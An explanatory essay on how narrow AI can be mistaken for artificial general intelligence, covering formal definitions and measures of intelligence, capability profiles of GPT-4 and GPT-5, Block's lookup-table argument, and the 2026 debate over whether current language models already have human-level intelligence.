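# Narrow AI Mistaken for General Intelligence: Whether It Can Happen, How, and What Follows

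## What narrow, general and mistaken for AGI mean

Narrow AI is software that is competent only at the kinds of task for which its makers built, trained or prepared it. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can explain a chess opening, translate a lease and write code to sort a list, without being told in advance which task to expect. It therefore seems to have the general intelligence that Deep Blue lacked. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system with abilities as broad as a human's, including the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. But a program might also answer questions on any subject because its makers had prepared it, deliberately or not, for a very large number of subjects. It would then be narrow AI with wide coverage. The two can look alike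 to a user, so people can mistake one for the other.

The term AGI grew out of this contrast. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field and wanted a word for its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the word as "a pejorative" for everybody else's work. Definitions have multiplied since, and they differ on the very point that makes the chatbot hard to place.

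### Skill, breadth and adaptability

People call a machine generally intelligent on three different grounds. The oldest is skill at a single hard task. In the 1970s, many thought that playing chess well took the whole of rational thought, so a machine that could do it would need planning, learning and the rest. This reasoning works well enough for people. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. The reasoning fails for a chess program, because its skill comes from search and from what its programmers know about the game. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never proves a machine intelligent unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range of other tasks.

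Breadth is the number and variety of tasks that a system can already do. Adaptability is the ability to become competent at tasks that neither the system nor its builders prepared for. Deep Blue had neither. To illustrate its lack of adaptability, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine in *Universal Intelligence* that the rules of chess are changed. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

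The mention of builders in that definition matters because a program's success may reflect its builders' knowledge. Suppose an engineer studies one type of IQ test question, works out how to solve it, and writes the method as a program. The program can then answer questions of that type that are new to it, but the engineer already knew the type, and in Chollet's view the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. He therefore separates "system-centric" generalization, to situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalization, to situations new to both the system and its developers. Only developer-aware generalization is evidence of adaptability, and outsiders will find it hard to recognize if they don't know what the developers had seen.

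### Two formal measures

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action based on the history of events so far. An environment μ (mu), such as a game, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight,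 so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Υ (upsilon), the agent's "universal intelligence", is the weighted sum of V over all environments in E. Following Occam's razor, the weights favor agents that look for simple patterns before complicated ones.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Its V is very high for chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and V is low nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but its Υ is higher than Deep Blue's because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

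Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no procedure computes K in general. Υ still serves as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as a rise in a system's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, or in its expected performance over some other very broad set of tasks. The agent in the formula has to find out which of infinitely many environments it is in, so breadth on that scale almost requires adaptability. Any practical substitute uses a finite list of tests, though, and developers can prepare a system for those tests.

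Chollet's measure addresses this problem by charging for the preparation. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and in slightly simplified notation the formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ], with the inner sum over curricula C

T is a task from some chosen scope, such as the things people do. θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω (omega) is the value placed on doing so. A curriculum C is one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that remains to be found given both the initial system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. P, for priors, is the share of the solution built into the system at the start. E here is experience, the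 relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale as P.

Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needed experience worth 0.4. The second needed 2.4 because it had to process the same information many times. The fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for the first and 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2 for the second, a difference an examiner would miss by looking only at final performance.

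This formula also rests on Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice Chollet offers a benchmark instead, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its grid puzzles require only elementary notions such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and each task is meant to be new to the test-taker. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. This is a fair objection to ARC as a measure, but it does not undermine the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

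### How breadth comes without adaptability

Chollet says a developer can "buy" skill for a system by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. His extreme example is a table that stores past situations with a good response to each. Given a new situation, it returns the response stored for the most similar past one. How well it generalizes depends entirely on its measure of similarity, which more data doesn't improve. Yet with enough data, it will master any video game for which the developer can generate unlimited examples. If the developer repeated this for a thousand games, the system would have a broad range of skills but would be no quicker than before at learning another game.

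OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, is a milder case. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below championship level found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet also argues that a benchmark covering many tasks still tests only skill if the developers know all the tasks in advance.

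Language models have breadth on a much larger scale, because their training text contains examples of an enormous range of tasks. It is therefore hard to find a task and be sure that nothing like it was in the text. This breadth does not show whether language models are adaptable. Chollet himself allows that a machine that learns from data may be intelligent, and his judgment that deep learning (the technique behind these models) generalized only locally dates from 2019, before today's chatbots.

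In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want to drop the idea of intelligence as a hidden property and define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They show that the models that do best on ARC don't reliably give the answers people prefer or do best at practical work such as extracting names from text. They also imagine three engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity serves all the games. The third optimizes across all three games and succeeds.

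This is evidence against hidden faculties, but much weaker evidence against adaptability, since the successful robot has practiced every game in the example and might be helpless at tennis. If the distribution includes tasks that nobody prepared for, expected performance already partly measures adaptability, and the disagreement with Chollet narrows to one about words. Otherwise, the definition covers only breadth.

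### A difference of kind or of degree

Goertzel, whose book gave AGI its name, holds that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong powers of generalization is qualitatively different from creating and studying narrow ones. He calls this the "core AGI hypothesis". On this view, combining narrow competences should not be expected to produce AGI. The definition that he and Cassio Pennachin adopted, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created.

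The rival view treats generality as a matter of degree. Its best-known statement is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which grades systems by both performance and generality. An "Emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated the chatbots available in September 2023 as "Emerging AGI", although they were already "Competent" at short essays and simple coding.

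The levels in Morris and colleagues' scheme, however, measure only performance. The scheme divides generality into just two columns, narrow and general, and Scientific American notes that it does not specify how many tasks separate them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality by breadth, from a single specialty (G.1) to the entire range of human cognitive tasks (G.5). They place the Go-playing program AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. Morris and colleagues have no such scale, but they require a general system to be able to learn new skills, so their definition of "general" includes adaptability.

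Human intelligence is also less general than it feels, which is another reason to think of generality as a matter of degree. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but Chollet reports that they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules when asked for the longest route. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also treats human intelligence as a collection of specialized capabilities, and proposes that the goal should be learning new skills quickly and efficiently rather than human-level generality.

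The graded view seems to describe systems better. It does not refute Goertzel's hypothesis, which is about research, because results could lie along a smooth scale even if the upper end required different methods. But the choice of view affects what it means to be wrong about a chatbot. If narrow and general systems differ in kind, the error is to put the chatbot in the wrong class, whereas if they differ in degree, the error is to overestimate, by a little or a lot, how far its competence extends beyond its preparation.

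### One profile, several scores

Attempts to score real systems show how much definitions matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition that underlies most modern IQ tests, and makes each worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100. Two OpenAI models scored as follows.

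| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which the tests measure with requests like recalling the ending of a story draft from the day before. These gaps may not show in ordinary use, because a strong ability can sometimes make up for a missing one (a "capability contortion").

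GPT-5's total of 57 puts it a little more than halfway to AGI only if strengths make up for weaknesses. The total is ten times the ordinary average of its ten scores, so a system that scored 5.7 on everything would also get 57. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero for GPT-5 because one of its scores is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes. His method is to raise every score to a power p, average them, and undo the power at the end. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average; as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean; at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest scores dominate. He then averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7. (He used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.)

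The 24 percent figure is somewhat arbitrary because it depends partly on how Fourati handles a score of zero. A zero would break the calculation for negative p, so he replaces it with one millionth. That substitution alone makes his geometric mean for GPT-5 16 percent, when the true value is zero. With the ten scores in the table, substituting one thousandth would give about 31 percent, and one billionth about 8 percent. The exercise does show that nobody can say how general GPT-5 is without first deciding how far excellence at mathematics can compensate for a missing memory.

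None of these numbers isolates adaptability either. Hendrycks and colleagues include a subtest by that name, based on a card-sorting task in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from simple feedback. GPT-5 scored zero on it. But the subtest is worth only one point in a hundred, so a system could fail it completely and still score 99. The parts of the test that bear most directly on learning something new, which also include induction and memory storage, make up 15 points in total. Instead of an overall score, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a system's percentile among educated adults on each of ten faculties, including learning, and using private tasks that the system cannot have seen.

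These scores are from 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their own page, so there is no later total to compare with the 57. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) is the nearest thing to an update, though it uses different tests. It estimates eight capabilities for a range of systems and finds Google's two Gemini 3 models, which have since had successors, highest overall. The better models have higher profiles of much the same shape, and the order of strengths and weaknesses hardly varies between systems. Language, factual memory and social cognition are near the top, while planning of actions and object permanence (the knowledge that things persist when out of sight) are near the bottom.

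AI performance can also be uneven within a single task or between similar questions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly failing at a task about chess endgames. It had already loaded a chess library that could have checked whether its proposed positions were valid, and it had more than enough programming skill to use the library, but it continued with the failing approach. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from an experience familiar to most users, in which an AI answers one question clearly and correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same.

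### When it is a mistake

Someone mistakes narrow AI for AGI when they credit a system with adaptability it lacks, on evidence that shows only skill or breadth. Suppose a manager watches a chatbot draft a contract, answer a tax question and debug a spreadsheet, and concludes that it could learn the firm's own procedures as a new employee would. The manager has seen evidence only of breadth, and has made the mistake if the chatbot cannot learn the procedures. If it can, the manager's belief is true but poorly supported, which is a different fault and may do no harm.

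Whether someone has mistaken narrow AI for AGI also depends on the definition of AGI, so the accusation is incomplete unless it specifies one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI, because they could discuss so many topics and perform so many tasks. By that standard, people who called ChatGPT generally intelligent were not mistaken. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but also require reliable performance, and rate the models only "Emerging". GPT-4, a 2023 model, scores 27 percent on the ten-ability test. Chollet's definition can't be applied until somebody has measured how efficiently the model learns, and OpenAI's own definition is based on economically valuable work.

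A claim that an AI is generally intelligent should also name the system it describes, because the claim can be false of a model but true of the model combined with its harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. People usually use a model through a harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the two together, but admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when its harness improves, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

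The opposite mistake is to deny a system's adaptability on evidence that shows only gaps in its abilities. A score of zero for memory storage or a botched chess endgame is evidence of a particular weakness, but it doesn't show that everything the system does well is rehearsed. People with severe amnesia also store almost no new memories, and we don't conclude from this that their reasoning is an imitation.

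## Could a perfect imitation of general intelligence lack it?

A manager who overrates a chatbot can discover the mistake by giving it a job it fails at. A perfect imitation would never fail, so no such test could reveal that it lacked general intelligence. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether a machine must be intelligent if it always answers as an intelligent person would, and in 2026 the debate turned to language models already in use. Whether such a machine would be conscious is a separate question.

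### Judging by conversation

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought that trying to answer the original question from the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll. *how and why chatgpt failed the turing test* (2023) quotes his description of the substitute as "expressed in relatively unambiguous words". In the usual version of the game, known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine in one room and a person in another for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

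Turing meant passing the test to be enough to show thought, but not necessary. He accepted that a machine might think in some unhuman way and fail, but saw no need to worry about this if a machine could be built that played the game well. He was also asking about thought in general. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing's paper has "intelligence" in its title but hardly uses the word afterwards.

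Still, the test appeals to anyone interested in general intelligence. A pass looks like evidence of breadth, because the judge may raise any subject, and of adaptability, because the judge may invent a card game, explain the rules and ask for a move.

### Block's machine

The best-known reply is the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block begins by improving the test. Human judges can be gullible or prejudiced against a machine with an odd style, so he removes the judge and supposes that someone could define what makes a reply "sensible". He also allows for people who are paralyzed or choose to act stupid, since they are still intelligent. Under the improved definition, intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

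He then describes a machine that has this capacity and no intelligence:

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because there are only so many keys to press in an hour.
2. A large and clever team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker is sensible throughout. To keep the personality consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
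3. The team records these strings on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge types, so it is intelligent by the improved definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses in the philosophy of AI now start from it.

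The example also works without typing. Block argues that an intelligent being could have sense organs that distinguish only finitely many signals, as a digital camera does. A team could then in principle list a suitable action for every possible sequence of signals, and a robot could follow the list.

Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, so he isn't changing the meaning of "intelligent". His example is a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and carries the second's reply back to the first. Anyone who learns of this method stops thinking Jones is a genius, without having to redefine "genius".

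Block thinks the machine is stupid because it only matches and copies, not because its answers are borrowed, as the Jones example might suggest. He says in a footnote that it would be no more intelligent if the same tapes had come together by a cosmic accident, with no clever team behind them. Block admits that he cannot say how rich a process has to be to count as intelligent, but he does not think it has to be a human process. He imagines Martians who think by quite different mechanisms and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

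The machine is an extreme case of narrow AI. Its builders have prepared for every conversation that fits into an hour, so no task within that hour is unfamiliar to them. If someone explains a new card game to the machine, it plays well because the builders wrote out those replies too. In the sixty-first minute it has no reply to anything. Block responds that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. But human limits come from fatigue and death, not from the point where somebody's preparation stopped. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, goes further and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

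### The size of the table

Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table with a row for every 1,000-word exchange would have 10,000^1,000 = 10^4000 rows. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and the table would need that many rows for exchanges of only twenty words.

Most of those rows are gibberish, and leaving them out makes the table much smaller but still infeasible. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences then gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, and the count passes the number of atoms in the observable universe at the sixth sentence. Block also suggests storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say. The count then depends only on the judge's fifty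 sentences, which still leaves 10^750 branches. He also suggests using Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, which cuts the 1,000-word table from 10^4000 rows to about 10^2929.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculated how long a test a memorizing machine could pass given two physical limits: how much information a region of space can hold and how long signals take to cross it. He concludes that the test could last no more than a few seconds, a result he summarizes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

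Block had anticipated this kind of objection and thought it irrelevant, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could conceivably have that capacity without being intelligent, so one conceivable exception is enough to refute the claim. He seems to be right that no amount of sensible behavior logically entails intelligence.

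But people who take a chatbot for a general intelligence usually treat its behavior as evidence of intelligence, not as logical proof. A lookup table larger than the universe is not a plausible explanation of that behavior. Shieber accepts that passing the Turing test does not entail intelligence, but argues that the test can reveal whether the missing conditions hold. Passing a long enough test rules out the lookup table, because the table required would be too large to exist.

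### What a buildable system has to do instead

A machine of feasible size has to compress, producing its replies from far fewer stored parts than there are conversations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates what tables lack with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so contains no answer to 13 × 12. That table has 144 entries, while long multiplication needs only the 100 products of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

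*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this contrast into a measure, "intelligence density":

I = log₂ N ÷ C

N is the number of different inputs the system handles, and C is its size in bits. A table with m rows of b bits each has a density of log₂ m ÷ (m × b), which shrinks as the table grows. The 144-entry multiplication table, with 8 bits for each product, has a density of 7.2 ÷ 1,152, or about 0.006. A table of all 100-word conversations has a density of about 10^−400. A short program for long multiplication has a far higher density than any table, because N rises with the size of the numbers while the program hardly grows.

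This gives a reason to call Block's machine stupid that doesn't depend on who made it. But it doesn't show that a compact system is generally intelligent, because a compact program that multiplies numbers of any size can still only multiply. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that first memorized answers, then learned a general algorithm for computing them, and finally discarded what it had memorized. This shows that training can produce more than stored answers, but not that the network is generally intelligent, because an algorithm can be general in this sense while solving only one type of problem.

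So a system could still fall between the giant table and general intelligence. It might contain thousands of compact procedures, each general within its own domain, but have no way of coping with a task outside all of them. Block himself suggests something similar, that a modest number of stored conversations plus a set of conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and stop listening. Physics does not rule out such a patchwork. How good it could be is an empirical question outside the scope of Block's argument.

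The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to repair the definition by adding that the system must avoid exponential search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the work. Block answers that this addition concedes his point, since it is a condition on inner processing. He offers another counterexample, a computer that calculates a person's behavior by simulating every neuron. It needs no exponential search, and Block says it arguably doesn't think, though he admits that his case is incomplete. Whether the simulation thinks hardly matters for questions about adaptability. An accurate simulation of somebody's brain would learn a new job as that person would, and an employer who relied on it to do so would not be mistaken.

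### The case that current models have general intelligence

In February 2026, Nature published Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by four researchers whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They answer yes. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It needs breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them.
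2. Individual people have general intelligence. It therefore cannot require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman ability, which individuals lack. It cannot require a human kind of mind either, since the brain is only one possible design.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same standard should apply to machines.
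4. Current models perform at a level that would settle the matter for a person.
5. General intelligence explains this performance better than the alternatives do, such as the recombination of memorized text.

The fifth step makes the argument an inference to the best explanation. In such an inference, we conclude that something is probably true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a rash. Showing that Block's machine is conceivable is not enough to refute such an argument.

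Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego describes three tiers of evidence for the fourth step. The first, the Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second, the expert level, consists of gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third is not a fair requirement because so few people reach it.

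Critics objected to the first two steps. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story argued that the definition seems to shift. It starts from what humans can do, but Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies by calling the demand for a body anthropocentric. They point out that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it would fail the definition because it could not do the human tasks that involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could consistently restrict the definition to tasks a person could do through a keyboard, but their conclusion would then be less striking.

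Agency raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues grant that models rarely start anything unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when a situation changes. A contributor to the discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, supports this view by arguing that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so competence includes working out what is worth doing. Another contributor replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies have commercial and safety reasons for not letting models choose larger goals. If that is right, models' lack of initiative reflects how companies design their products more than what the technology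 can do.

The most serious difficulty is that children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but if general intelligence includes adaptability, they are not equally intelligent, and the difference will appear when both have to learn another game. Chollet's measure of intelligence rewards efficient learning, so by that measure Chen and colleagues have conceded the objection. They can answer that training a model corresponds to evolution as well as to childhood, and that the fair comparison is how quickly a trained model learns a new task from instructions and a few examples. That answer is reasonable, but their case then depends on tests of such learning, and olympiad medals don't measure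 it directly.

### Whether it matters how a system was made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the third step in a comment at Daily Nous. A shopper can tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery store grew on a tree. A glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. Maudlin thinks the same holds for intelligence. When a person answers well, part of the evidence is knowing that a human brain produced the answer without help from a phone. The evidence is different for a computer that engineers built to produce such answers, so the inference may fail. He does not consider this a bias against machines, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information.

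A little probability theory supports him. The odds that a system has general ability, as against well-prepared coverage, change according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | general ability) ÷ P(answer | coverage only)

Suppose a model correctly answers a common type of exam question. If both hypotheses give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If a student answers the same question without notes, the ratio is different. Hardly any student could have memorized answers to so many questions, so "coverage only" might give the correct answer a probability of 0.09, which makes the ratio 10. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the same answer can be good evidence about a person and no evidence about a model.

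The rule also shows how a model's output could justify the conclusion. On a problem unlike anything in its training, the probability of success might be 0.6 given general ability and only 0.05 given coverage, a ratio of 12. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether sufficiently good output could ever persuade him, he said no and cited the lookup table as proof. The table does prove that output never *guarantees* intelligence, but output could still make intelligence overwhelmingly likely. Maudlin adds that the table's size doesn't matter, because language models are unintelligent systems with generally good outputs and are smaller than the visible universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

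The fact that people built a system cannot be enough to show that it lacks intelligence. Block says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving, "the intelligence it exhibits is its own", just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. The team in his example wrote every reply, whereas the developers of a language model write almost none of its replies and often could not. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature piece with three others, says in Johnson's account that researchers built these systems without understanding why they succeeded.

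Models learn from an immense stock of human writing, much of it worked answers, and this does weaken the inference. A contributor at Leiter Reports holds that the intelligence belongs to the people whose work the software aggregates. But another notes that developers now also train models by letting them practice on problems with checkable answers, so the models also learn from their own successes and failures. Maudlin is right that a system's history bears on what its behavior shows, but the history of current models contains evidence for both explanations.

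### The same answers from different processes

In a second reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the definition because the original idea of AGI required adaptability as well as breadth. They also distrust the fourth step, since developers can prepare systems for benchmarks. But they object mainly to inferring underlying abilities from behavior. In a 1964 experiment they cite, pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that did not, then sorted pictures they had never seen. This did not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

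For evidence about language models, they cite *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi also co-wrote. In the first of the study's two parts, six models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, read the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and labeled each site reliable or unreliable. Loru and colleagues compared these labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, with GPT-4o mini labeling 32 percent of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. The models made this mistake most often with right-leaning sites.

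Loru and colleagues repeated the task, giving the models only each site's web address. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 without it, while GPT-4o mini went from 0.79 to 0.77. The models apparently relied heavily on what they had already learned about each outlet and little on the page itself.

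In the second part, fifty Italian volunteers without training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at six Italian news sites and up to two articles from each, and gave a verdict. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the two groups could be compared on 27 sites. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparency about ownership highly, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers often ranked it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The volunteers' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77 percent of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable.

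This is weaker support than Quattrociocchi and colleagues need, because they want a case in which people and models give the same answers by different processes. The models' answers matched the experts', but nobody observed how the experts worked. The study did compare the models' procedures with the volunteers', but those two groups also gave different answers. The results could even suggest that the agents judged more like professionals than ordinary people did. Recognizing an outlet by its name doesn't show a lack of intelligence either, because an experienced editor would do the same. Loru and colleagues present the criteria and keywords as indirect evidence about heuristics. They did not measure whether the volunteers ranked accuracy first because they were deliberating; that is their interpretation.

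Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that the human evaluators often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts. This difference would matter if it held up, but the volunteers in Loru and colleagues' study gave a yes-or-no verdict and ratings from 1 to 5, and the main article reports no measure of confidence or withheld judgment. The models in the study are also several generations old.

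Chen and colleagues can cite Block's Martians to reply that a different process may still be an intelligent one. Their critics need to identify a process of the wrong kind, and one candidate is interpolation, or filling in between examples already seen. A contributor at Leiter Reports argues that language models can do nothing else. Another, who has written a book on the subject, doubts that the idea applies. When each input has thousands of dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the region that the training examples span, so nearly everything a model does counts as extrapolation. The same contributor cites research on the internal workings of models that found circuits for continuing patterns that first appear in the user's text, which is hard to call retrieval. These circuits are evidence that models have some general mechanisms, but not that they have enough to cover every task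 a person could learn.

The critics' weakest argument is about mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the systems had mostly searched through and recombined existing techniques and some of the problems were obscure. This was a fair description in early 2026. AI systems have since proved much harder and more famous conjectures, and obscurity cannot explain those successes. Chen and colleagues now have better evidence of depth than when they wrote, though it comes from one domain, where a computer can check the answers.

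### Disputes about the word and disputes about behavior

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly what every system would do. All sides agree on what Block's machine would type, and differ only on whether to call it intelligent. People could likewise agree on what a mind that works only through text would do, and still disagree on whether its intelligence is *general*. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer to the question in their title is yes in one sense and no in another. It adds that "AGI" makes people think of science-fiction robots, so a yes sounds like a bigger claim than it is.

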